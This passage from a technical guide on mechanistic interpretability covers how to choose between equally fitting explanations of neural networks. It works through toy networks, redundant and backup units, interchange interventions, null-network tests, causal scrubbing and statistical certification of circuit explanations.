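Some researchers accept several explanations. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the network, so two that do this equally well are equally good. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics use different terms but make identical predictions.

Some models that fit equally well can still be separated by experiment. Models 1 and 2 of the three-input network, which compute a AND b first and b AND c first, respectively, agree on all eight inputs but disagree on 12 of the 64 swaps of h, so making those 12 swaps in the network would test them. Someone who only wants to predict the output can use either model, but someone who plans to edit h needs to know which is right.

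Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should discover it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realists still need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Both views therefore lead to the same practical question of whether any intervention that matters would give different results under the remaining explanations.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for anyone who wants a single explanation. These might require the explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, and the analyst to show that any component left out has no causal role. Such a rule matters most when two parts of a network do the same thing.

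### Two units that do the same job

Suppose the three-input network has a second internal unit, h′, and a new output rule:

h = max(0, a + b − 1)

h′ = max(0, a + b − 1)

y = 1 if h + h′ + 2c is at least 3, and 0 otherwise

The units h and h′ are equal on every input, and the network still outputs 1 only on (1, 1, 1). The table shows what happens on that input when we set parts of the network to zero.

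| Removed | h + h′ + 2c | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 |
| h | 3 | 1 |
| h′ | 3 | 1 |
| h and h′ | 2 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 0 |

On the other seven inputs, y is already 0 and removing parts can't raise it. In this example of overdetermination, an analyst who removes one part at a time will therefore conclude that neither h nor h′ matters, even though the network can't output 1 without at least one of them.

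An analyst who looks for circuits instead will find more than one perfect circuit, since h and c form one and so do h′ and c. The two are the same size, and exchanging h and h′ leaves the network unchanged, so the analyst cannot use simplicity to choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same result for a smaller network, in which two units copy the input and the output is on if either unit is.

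Switching units on as well as off separates these circuits. On (0, 1, 1), both units are 0 and the sum is 2, so y is 0. Setting h′ to 1 raises the sum to 3 and y to 1. The circuit made of h and c omits h′, so it wrongly predicts no change and is ruled out. Setting h to 1 rules out the other small circuit in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* recommends this combination of ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones for circuit searches in general. Injection alone can mislead because it may switch on a pathway that the network never uses. That isn't a problem here because h′ is 1 on the ordinary inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

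Interchange interventions also detect the duplicate. If we align Model 1's variable a AND b with h alone, the IIA is 58/64, or 90.6%. All six failures occur when the base is (1, 1, 1) and a AND b is false on the source. They fail because h′ keeps the output at 1 after the swap. If we treat h and h′ as one variable and swap them together, the IIA is 100%, and we don't have to decide which unit is the "real" a AND b.

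### Backups in language models

Language models contain a related kind of redundancy, often called self-repair. Researchers studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small found "backup heads", attention heads that take over when others are ablated. Later work described a similar "hydra effect".

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* calls this preemption instead of overdetermination, because the backup has no effect until the main component is gone. (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts both under overdetermination.) We can add a backup unit g to the original three-input network to see the difference:

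g = ½ max(0, a + b − 1 − h)

y = max(0, h + g + c − 1)

The backup g is 0 on every ordinary input. If we remove h on (1, 1, 1), g rises to ½ and y falls from 1 to ½, so h looks half as important as it would without a backup. Removing g alone has no effect, but removing it after h lowers y from ½ to 0. An analyst can therefore find this kind of backup by removing the components already found and then testing the others again.

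*Missed Causes* concludes that single ablations find the main component in such cases and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup is partial, as it is here. Without the factor of ½, removing h would leave y at 1, and single ablations would miss both units.

Duplicates like h and h′ are much harder to find through ablation, because ablating either one alone has no effect that would prompt a search for the other. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and each combination requires a separate run on every input.

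It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. In 2024, *Missed Causes* said that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although redundancy is common in neural networks. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each one still makes a measurable difference. But that difference can be small if what they act on is already close to its maximum, and a search that keeps only components with effects above a cut-off could then drop all of them.

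More varied inputs can help separate models that fit equally well. In the paper's example, one neuron for geographical terms and another for political terms both activate a third neuron for country names. The first two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but on other texts one will be active without the other.

### Choosing an intervention that separates the candidates

When an analyst has a short list of candidate models, it is best to look for an intervention on which their predictions differ before running the network. High-level models take almost no computing to run, so the analyst can work out every candidate's prediction for every swap in advance.

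For Models 1 and 2 of the original three-input network, 12 of the 64 base–source pairs give different predictions after a swap of h:

| Source | Bases that separate the models | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Any with c = 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1, 1) | Any with a = 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Any in which exactly one of a and c is 1 | 4 |

If the network follows one of the two models exactly, testing any one of these 12 pairs is enough to decide between them. An analyst who draws pairs at random, with replacement, has a 12 in 64 chance of picking a useful one each time, and needs 15 draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Choosing pairs deliberately helps more when disagreements are rarer. If only one swap in 1,000 separated the models, random sampling would need about 3,000 draws for the same chance.

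One swap may not be enough when there are more candidates. The swap from (1, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1) also rules out Model 3 (a AND c first), because only Model 1 predicts the network's output of 1. If the network had output 0, the analyst would have needed another swap, such as from (0, 1, 1) into (1, 0, 0), to separate Models 2 and 3. With n yes-or-no results, an analyst can distinguish at most 2ⁿ models.

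Analysts can also measure variables other than the final output y. On (1, 1, 0), changing a from 1 to 0 leaves y at 0 because c is 0. But h changes from 1 to 0, which shows directly that h depends on a.

*Missed Causes* used this idea on Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "the next number", but nothing in the circuit led into it, so it was unclear how the model computed it. The paper repeated the search, scoring features by their effect on this feature's activation instead of on the model's output. The new search found features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The original search had left these out because it kept only features with enough effect on the output. Including every such link would make the graph unreadable, so the analyst still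 has to decide which intermediate steps are worth explaining.

### Updating when the results are noisy

The comparison so far assumes that the right model never mispredicts a swap, which is unrealistic for large networks. Suppose the right model mispredicts 10% of swaps, perhaps because the alignment is slightly off. One failed prediction is then not enough to reject a model, but the analyst can still use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly the results favour each candidate.

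Suppose Models 1 and 2 start with equal probability, and the network does what Model 1 predicts on a swap where they disagree. That result has a probability of 0.9 if Model 1 is right and 0.1 if Model 2 is right, so

P(Model 1 | result) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Each further result multiplies the odds by 9 if it favours Model 1 and divides them by 9 if it favours Model 2.

| Results on separating swaps | Odds, Model 1 to Model 2 | Probability of Model 1 |
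|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 for Model 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 for Model 1 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 3 for Model 1 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 3 for Model 1, 1 for Model 2 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

The other 52 swaps don't change the odds, because both models make the same prediction for each one.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Repeating a swap on a deterministic network gives the same result, so repeats add no evidence. Errors in different swaps can also have the same cause. For example, if the alignment always fails when c is 1, three failures with c = 1 are hardly more informative than one.

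The prior probabilities also depend on how the analyst lists the candidates. If the list includes Model 1 twice, once with "true" stored as 1 and once with "true" stored as 0, and every entry gets the same prior probability, Model 1 starts at 67% instead of 50%. The analyst should merge equivalent versions before assigning priors, which could remove many of the XOR explanations.

A more serious problem is that the probabilities always add up to 100%, even if every candidate is wrong. Suppose that in ten separating swaps, five results match one model's predictions and five match the other's. The calculation gives each model a probability of 50%, which looks like ordinary uncertainty between the two. But each model got five swaps wrong, and a model with a 10% error rate would get five or more wrong less than 0.2% of the time. It is more likely that neither model is right, so it is important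 to report how well the best candidate fits as well as its probability.

### Interventional Separation Selection

Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), a method from September 2026, turns the search for disagreements into a procedure with a guarantee. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give every allowed intervention a cost, which is higher the more it changes the original situation, and set a limit R. The procedure is then:

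1. List every candidate model that fits the ordinary observations.
2. Find an allowed intervention, costing at most R, on which two remaining candidates disagree. By default, choose the cheapest.
3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no allowed intervention within the limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

If the true model is on the original list, every candidate remaining at the end matches the real system on every allowed intervention up to the limit, including those that nobody ran. The true model is never discarded because it never makes a wrong prediction. At the end, all the remaining candidates make the same predictions, so they all match the true model. Each round removes at least one candidate, so the procedure always ends if the list is finite.

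The analyst can check the stopping condition without knowing which candidate is true. For continuous quantities, predictions disagree if they differ by more than a chosen tolerance, and the guarantee holds up to that tolerance.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on networks that take three handwritten digits as input. Digits below 5 count as small and the rest as large. If the first digit is small, the network should use the left one of the other two, and if it is large, the right one. The answer is 1 if the chosen digit is large. In the images available to the analyst, large digits were close to red and small digits close to green, so a network could get every answer right by using colour instead of shape.

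Ordinary accuracy wasn't enough to tell which it was doing. In a related test, the researchers trained plain image networks on 60,000 of these images. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but gave the wrong answer for the digits' shapes on 26% of images in which the researchers had edited one digit.

In the main experiment, each network had a separate internal unit for each digit. The analyst knew where these units were but not how they depended on shape and colour. Changing a digit's colour carried a penalty between 0 and 1, depending on how far the colour moved, and replacing the digit with one of the other size carried a penalty of 1. With a limit of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05 in the output probability, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, with an average total penalty of 4.0. The average total was 5.3 for randomly chosen interventions that separated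 at least two candidates, and 33.9 for interventions chosen entirely at random.

The true model was among the candidates for 96% of images. For those images, the guarantee held in all 1,728 runs when checked against every allowed intervention. For the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

These results are encouraging, but the guarantee covers only changes to one image at a time. The certificates with a limit of 0.5 cover only changes of colour, because replacing a digit counts as a larger change. The method also needs a finite set of allowed interventions and models simple enough to compare exactly. In the worst case, its computing time grows exponentially. In a language model, variables are usually spread over many activations, so the analyst would first have to find an alignment between the variables and the activations.

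### When every candidate makes the same mistake

ISS tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree, so it can't detect a mistake they all share. This happened in a demonstration with networks in which the unit for the first digit had no effect on the output. A separate part of each network read that digit and determined where to look, but every candidate model relied on the unit that had no effect.

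ISS still predicted the networks' behaviour correctly when the analyst could change only the image. When the analyst could also set the unit directly, the certificates were often false, and with a cost limit of 1, 97% of runs ended in a false certificate. ISS did not try setting the unit because every candidate predicted the same result from doing so.

The remedy is to set aside some interventions for random tests after ISS has finished. Twenty random tests exposed 69% of the false certificates. If the remaining candidates are wrong on a share ρ of the allowed interventions, about ln(1/β)/ρ random tests will reveal at least one mistake with probability 1 − β. For example, if they are wrong on 10% of interventions, about 30 tests give a 95% chance of finding a mistake.

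The network with the duplicate unit h′ has the same weakness. Suppose the only candidates are Models 1 and 2, both aligned with h alone, and ISS swaps h from (1, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1). The network outputs 1, as Model 1 predicts, so ISS discards Model 2 and certifies Model 1. If ISS had first swapped h from (0, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 1), h′ would have kept the output at 1, as Model 2 predicts, and ISS would have certified Model 2 instead.

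Neither certificate is valid, because neither candidate includes h′. Model 1, for example, is wrong on six of the 64 swaps. An analyst testing swaps at random would need 31 draws for a 95% chance of finding one of these errors. The analyst would then have to return to the choice of variables and add a candidate in which h and h′ form a group.

### When to stop and report a set of models

Once no intervention of a given kind can separate the remaining models, running more of that kind won't help. The analyst should then report all the remaining models, along with the interventions that were allowed. When two pathways are each sufficient, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests saying that either one is enough.

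Suppose an analyst can choose the inputs to the original three-input network but can't read or change h. After eight runs, Models 1, 2 and 3 all still fit the data. The analyst could usefully report that the network outputs 1 only when a, b and c are all 1, that the data don't show which two inputs it combines first, and that copying the value of h from the run on (1, 1, 0) into the run on (0, 1, 1) would show whether Model 1 is right. Someone who can read and change h could then run that experiment.

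Analysts may also have to stop because they run out of time or computing power. ISS then still gives a partial guarantee, which covers interventions less demanding than the least demanding one that would separate two remaining candidates. If ISS discards every candidate, the true model was not on the list, and the analyst has to reconsider the variables or the form of the model.

It may be sensible to stop even earlier if the remaining models differ only on interventions that nobody plans to use. But this depends on the purpose, so the report should list the differences for readers with other plans.

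### Testing whether two networks share an explanation

Researchers sometimes need to know only whether two networks work the same way. If a small model works the same way as a large one, they could interpret the small one and apply the result to both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares the sets of networks that implement each interpretation, so researchers don't have to choose one explanation for each network. The XOR results suggest that choosing one may be impossible.

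Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so the paper estimates equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. Take networks A and B, and make variants of each by changing components outside its circuit for the task. These changes shouldn't affect how the network does the task.
2. Compare A's activations with those of another variant of A and those of B. The measure of distance is how badly a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's.
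3. Score 1 if A is at least as close to its own variant as to B, and 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same starting from B, and repeat both comparisons n times.

If s is the total score, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If each network is always closer to its own variants, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If the other network is closer half the time, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1, because the distances provide no evidence that the networks work differently.

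The researchers first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. Congruity therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

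They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, a task for which earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to share an interpretation, as an earlier study had found.

This is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms provides. Models in the same family share much of their design and training, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms. A better test would include two models from one family that solve a task differently, or two from different families that solve it the same way.

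The method also requires the analyst to know which components are outside the circuit, so an unstable circuit could produce unsuitable variants. The proofs that link similar activations to equivalent interpretations also assume, among other things, that the two networks give similar outputs and that their activations preserve enough information about their circuits.

Congruity might help an analyst choose between rival explanations, although it doesn't identify the shared interpretation. The analyst could build a small network for each candidate algorithm, as the researchers did for their six, and compare the target network with each one. An algorithm with a high score would be worth testing with interventions. Those tests would still be necessary, because two networks can have similar activations but use them differently.

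## Testing the finished model

Comparing candidate models shows which one fits best, but they may all be wrong. The best-fitting model therefore also needs to be tested on interventions that were not used to build it.

An analyst can create such interventions from new inputs or hold back a whole kind of intervention for the test. For example, if the alignment came from swapping one variable at a time, the analyst can test it by swapping two together. Changing two parts at once can also expose duplicates such as the units h and h′.

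As with the choice of task, the analyst should write the predictions down before seeing any results.

### Chance baselines

Always predicting 0 has an IIA of 88% on the 64 swaps of h in the three-input network, higher than the 81% for Model 2, the wrong model. The table includes two more rules that don't describe the network's internals.

| Prediction rule | All 64 swaps | The 12 swaps that change the network's output | The other 52 swaps |
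|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (a AND b first) | 64 | 12 | 52 |
| Model 2 (b AND c first) | 52 | 6 | 46 |
| Always 0 | 56 | 6 | 50 |
| Same output as the base | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Same output as the source | 56 | 9 | 47 |

Model 2 does no better than a rule that always predicts a swap won't change the output. Such a rule can do well because most swaps don't.

Looking only at the 12 swaps that change the output helps, but it isn't enough. Copying the source's output gets nine of them right, and half of Model 2's mistakes are among the other 52, where it predicts changes that don't happen. It is better to report both columns, along with a score that allows for the best trivial rule:

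corrected score = (IIA − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

This gives 1 for Model 1 and −0.5 for Model 2.

Copying the source's output is an especially important baseline for variables close to the output. This baseline would have passed every swap in the GPT-2 addition network, so the full-sum variable's perfect score there was uninformative.

### Deciding when to stop

An IIA from a sample of swaps needs a margin of error. If the analyst draws n swaps independently, a standard bound says that, with 95% confidence, the true IIA is within

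√(ln(2/0.05) ÷ 2n)

of the sample figure. For 1,000 swaps, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

That bound holds only if the analyst chose n in advance. Someone who checks after every 100 swaps, and stops as soon as the interval lies entirely above 90%, has many chances to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals constructed so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value, however often the analyst looks. The simplest version spreads the 5% risk of error over every possible stopping point. Its intervals are safe but wide, with a margin of 9.5 percentage points at 1,000 swaps.

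A tighter version works like a series of bets. To test whether the true IIA could be m, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1, and after each swap multiplies it by

1 + λ(B − m)

B is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and λ is the size of the bet, which the analyst sets using only earlier results. If m is the true IIA, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, the analyst can reject m. Asiaee caps λ at ½, so for m = 0.9 each match multiplies the stake by at most 1.05. The first bet is zero and the next few grow to the cap, so rejecting m = 0.9 takes at least 64 swaps, even if every swap produces a match.

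Asiaee tried both versions on a classifier of handwritten digits, with explanations that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, every kept unit had a probability p of taking its value from another image. One explanation kept the 256 units whose activations varied most. At p = 0.1, its IIA was 99%, and the betting version needed 64 swaps to certify that it was above 90%, while the simpler version needed 1,141. At p = 0.5, its IIA was only 69%, so a certificate means little unless it states the kind of swap it covers.

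The certificates also don't show that an explanation is complete. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, restoring 13 attention heads to their normal values on corrupted prompts recovered 97% of the normal score on average, and after 357 prompts betting certified that the average was above 95%. Restoring only three heads recovered 96%. The recovery measure also counts overshoot as full recovery, which can hide prompts where the patch pushes the output too far.

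Analysts often search for failures, which biases a plain average. Asiaee's method corrects this by weighting the draws. Suppose 70% of draws come from all 64 swaps and 30% come only from the 12 that change the output. Each of those 12 then comes up 2.3 times as often as in an even sample, so it gets a weight of 1/2.3, or 0.43. Targeted sampling helps find failures but can slow down certification when failures are rare. For the explanation that needed 64 swaps, it raised the number to 131.

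None of this accounts for choosing the best of several explanations after seeing their scores. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% risk of error by the number of explanations compared.

### Null networks

A null network lacks the claimed mechanism, so a high score on it must come from something else. For example, one null network outputs 0 whatever happens to its internal unit. Model 1 and Model 2 each predict 0 on 56 of the 64 swaps, so both have an IIA of 88% on this network, and Model 2 fits it better than it fits the real network.

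*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test:

1. Choose a statistic T, such as probe accuracy, circuit faithfulness or IIA, and calculate it for the explanation of the real network.
2. Make B null networks, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights.
3. Run the whole method on each null network and calculate T again.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null networks whose T is at least as high as the real one's) ÷ (B + 1).

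Step 3 has to include any training or searching, because an alignment map flexible enough to pass the test on random networks will also get a high T on the nulls only if the analyst trains it from scratch on each one.

The extra 1 in step 4 counts the real network, because if training made no difference to T, the real network would be one more draw from the same family, equally likely to have any rank. The smallest possible p is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 null networks and 0.0099 for 100. An analyst who tests 12 layers and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 12 needs at least 239 null networks for any layer to pass.

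The paper applied the test to probes, using 100 null networks each time. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing at predicting whether film reviews were positive. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in the null networks, which had random weights, although the later layers came closer to a significant difference. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the null networks.

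The test measures how much training added to the probe's accuracy, and here it added too little to detect. BERT may still have information about sentiment, since random layers also pass along much of what the words reveal.

Another experiment kept the trained word vectors of Pythia 160M and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the latitude and longitude of named places. By the end of the network, this fell to about 38% with random layers and rose slightly with trained ones. The trained final layers clearly outperformed the random ones, but most of the location information the probe found was already in the word vectors.

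These experiments used different nulls because they were designed to answer different questions. The table shows the main options from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, with a question that each can be used to answer.

| Null | Question |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Randomise the layers but keep the word vectors | Did the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
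| Randomise one block of layers | Does the result depend on that block? |
| Rotate the activations at random | Is the result tied to particular neurons? |
| Shuffle the labels | Would the method find a pattern in any labels? |
| Use partly trained versions of the network | Did the result appear when the network learned the task? |

A null can be useless for some methods. For example, rotating the activations doesn't affect how well an ordinary linear probe can perform, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match.

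Comparison with a random network is also a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. Training changes a network in many ways, so a difference from random weights doesn't show that the network has the mechanism the explanation describes. A test with a 5% threshold also still accepts up to one in 20 findings from random networks.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A stronger test checks whether the parts in the explanation are enough to produce the behaviour, and whether the behaviour depends on them. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced an early method for this. It treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations can change without affecting behaviour. The experimenter replaces those activations with values from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

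In the three-input network, Model 1 implies that h carries only a AND b, so we can replace h on any input with its value on a random input that has the same a AND b. This never changes h, so the network still gives the correct output on all eight inputs. Model 2 implies that we can use any input with the same b AND c. For (1, 1, 1), we could then take h from (0, 1, 1), where it is 0, and this would wrongly change y from 1 to 0. Averaged over all the replacements Model 2 allows, the network's accuracy falls to 83.3%.

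The baseline for Model 2's 83.3% is 81.25%, the accuracy when h is replaced with its value on any random input. Model 2 therefore recovers only (83.3 − 81.25) ÷ (100 − 81.25), or 11%, of the accuracy lost to random replacement, while Model 1 recovers 100%.

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another network checks whether brackets balance. The test is limited because it uses only replacements that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. If the hypothesis is that h records the exact input, h can be replaced only with its own value, so the hypothesis passes perfectly. Interchange interventions would reveal this mistake because they also test whether predicted changes occur.

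Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar ideas into statistical tests for circuits. Three of them are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full network should be equally likely to outperform each other, within a tolerance.
- Independence: after the experimenter removes the circuit, how well the rest of the network does on a prompt should have no statistical relationship to how well the full network does.
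- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the test adds random paths to the circuit and removes edges from those.

The researchers applied these tests to six published circuits. The structure of two of the circuits was known because a compiler had built them into their networks.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
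|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated patterns | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "Greater than" | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit that fails a test can still have value. Shi and colleagues found that the circuits from trained networks were far from random, and that two of them could lose 20% of their edges with little effect.

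Passing isn't conclusive either, because each strict test treats the circuit as good unless there is enough evidence against it. With very few prompts, almost any circuit would pass. The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of the differences. A circuit passes if its output is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half, but fails if its output is always slightly too low.

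A more flexible test of sufficiency avoids the first of these problems by starting from the opposite assumption, such as that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. More data then makes a good circuit more likely to pass. A companion test of partial necessity also compares the circuit with random ones. The difficulty of both tests depends on how the analyst draws the random circuits, since random circuits of the same size are harder to beat than much smaller ones.

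Even the three strict tests can accept an incomplete explanation. In the network with duplicate units, the circuit made of h and c gives the right output on every input. Without this circuit, the network's output is always 0, and removing any of the circuit's edges breaks it. The circuit therefore passes all three tests, although it leaves out h′. Finding the omission requires changing h′ while the rest of the network is running.

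### Testing the tests on broken explanations

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built that check into a score called causal abstraction error (CAE). It works like this:

1. Set one or more variables in the high-level model to chosen values, and set the matching parts of the real system to states that represent those values.
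2. On some runs, also change parts of the system that the explanation ignores. The explanation predicts that this will have no effect.
3. Translate the system's resulting state into high-level variables and measure how far it is from the prediction.
4. Average this error over many interventions.

The researchers compared more than 30 metrics on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator–prey population, a computer chip and a small transformer. For each system, they had an accepted explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. They also designed six small cases in which a broken explanation is especially hard to notice. Metrics that measured only ordinary behaviour, sensitivity to inputs or stored information didn't reliably detect the broken explanations in these cases.

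| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without step 2 | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It omits a backup path that is normally off | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It has an intermediate value as 3x instead of 2x, and compensates later | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| It says the output depends on a variable that is only a side effect | Caught | Caught | Caught |
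| It has the wrong cut-off, which matters only for a value that inputs never produce | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It says a variable is a side effect when the output depends on it | Missed | Caught | Caught |

IIA can miss a wrong value, as in the 3x case. The system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. Both give 2x + 3. They also agree when m is copied from a source run, because the explanation's two errors still cancel. If m is set directly to 6, however, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. This difference is an error only if the alignment requires both versions of m to use the same units. If the analyst allows rescaling, 2x and 3x represent the same variable in different units.

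The results in the last two rows are the opposite of what an ordinary interchange intervention should produce. Such an intervention copies only values that real inputs produce, so it should miss the wrong cut-off. It should catch the error in the last row, because copying m changes the system's output but not the explanation's prediction. The paper's version of IIA presumably works differently from the usual one, so these rows are weak evidence about the IIA scores in other studies.

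The case for step 2 is stronger, because the two omissions can show up only if someone changes the omitted parts. Still, whether leaving out the backup path is an error depends on the model's purpose. The path never acts on ordinary inputs, so someone explaining normal behaviour could reasonably omit it, but someone planning to edit the network should know about it.

The wider benchmark provides little evidence about step 2. According to the paper, only two of the benchmark's systems had any ignored parts to change, and one of those had none according to its detailed description. The researchers also designed the six cases to expose the kinds of failure that CAE targets. An analyst using CAE can still choose a contrived alignment that passes.

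Méloux and colleagues report that about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish valid from broken explanations in most systems. They calculated the score 100 times for each explanation and compared the two sets of scores, but an analyst testing a new explanation has no valid one to compare it with. The rarity of errors is a better guide to how many interventions are needed. If an explanation is wrong on 1% of interventions, 30 random ones will miss every error 74% of the time. In the paper's tests on transformers of different sizes, the number of interventions needed increased as errors became rarer, but not as the network got larger.

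### Finding where the explanation fails

When an explanation fails, the pattern of failures can suggest what to fix.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Fails even on the swaps used for fitting | Wrong variable, or a poor alignment search | Another layer or a different variable |
| Passes on those swaps but fails on new content | The alignment map has memorised its examples | A simpler map or more varied inputs |
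| Scores as well on null networks | The method can fit almost anything | A more restricted method |
| Fails when ignored parts change | A missing variable or backup | Adding those parts to the explanation |
| Fails mainly on certain inputs | A distinction that the explanation doesn't make | Comparing those inputs with the rest |

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give a procedure for the last of these. It uses only inputs that the network gets right, so that the network's own mistakes don't look like failures of the explanation:

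1. Find the best alignment for the variable.
2. Join two inputs with a line if swaps between them succeed in both directions.
3. Search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs have a line.
4. Compare the inputs inside and outside the bucket, and train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Pîslar and colleagues also grouped inputs by successful swaps, but they used the groups to assign different algorithms to different inputs. Here the leftover inputs are evidence for revising the explanation, and the classifier tests whether the division holds on inputs not used to find it.

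The researchers trained GPT-2 small to compute (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, where each condition is true half the time. They deliberately started with a poor explanation whose only variable was the final answer. At one position in layer 7, the alignment for this variable had an IIA of about 78%. o₁ AND o₂ was false for nearly all the inputs in the main bucket and true for the others.

This pattern makes sense if the position carries only o₃. Among inputs where o₁ AND o₂ is false, o₃ equals the final answer, so swapping it has the same effect as swapping the answer. Among inputs where o₁ AND o₂ is true, the answer is true whatever o₃ is. Swaps can fail only when one input comes from each group. If the three conditions are independent, a position that carries only o₃ should have an IIA of about 81%, close to the measured figure.

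They therefore added o₁ AND o₂ as a variable and found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere. They then repeated the procedure on a weaker, earlier alignment for this variable, which separated o₁ from o₂. This gave them the full formula and ruled out (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃), which produces the same answers through different intermediate steps.

The procedure also worked on a task in which Google's language model Gemma 2 2B reads ten short statements and answers a question about one of them, such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs passed in both directions. The bucket contained mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis failed for questions about the middle statements. An earlier study had found the same pattern by checking each position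 by hand.

Li and colleagues then tested this division on unseen inputs. Choosing the inputs by position alone gave an IIA of 90%, and choosing them by SAE features gave 98%. These results support the claim that the hypothesis holds for part of the task, but they don't show how the model handles the middle of the list.

In another test, a high score inside the bucket was much less informative. The researchers looked for a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that carries the language spoken in a city. The subspace they found had an IIA of only 14.3% overall but about 98% within the buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. When two cities share a language, swapping the language should change nothing, so even a subspace that carried no information would score highly. The failure between languages is more useful because it shows that the subspace doesn't carry language in general.

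Before accepting a bucket, an analyst should count how many of its swaps are supposed to change the output. The researchers also note that their hypotheses were simple and mostly had one variable. With several interacting variables, small errors might add up until no large bucket remains.

### Fresh data after a revision

Failures that prompted a revision can't also be used to test it, because the analyst chose the revision to fix them. Trying many revisions on one test set creates the same problem less obviously. Suppose ten revised models each match the network on 80% of all swaps, and the analyst scores each of them on 100 swaps. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 86% on average, though the model that gets it is no better than the others.

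The three-way split of inputs used for alignment maps works here too. The analyst uses the middle group to look for failures and revise the model, and keeps the last group for a single final test. If the final test leads to another revision, the analyst moves its inputs to the middle group and needs new inputs to test the next version.

This requirement still applies with confidence sequences. They let an analyst stop early while testing one explanation, but a revised explanation has a different IIA, so its sequence has to start again on new swaps. The analyst also has to divide the allowed risk of error among the versions. If the number of revisions isn't known in advance, the first version can have a 2.5% risk, the next 1.25%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

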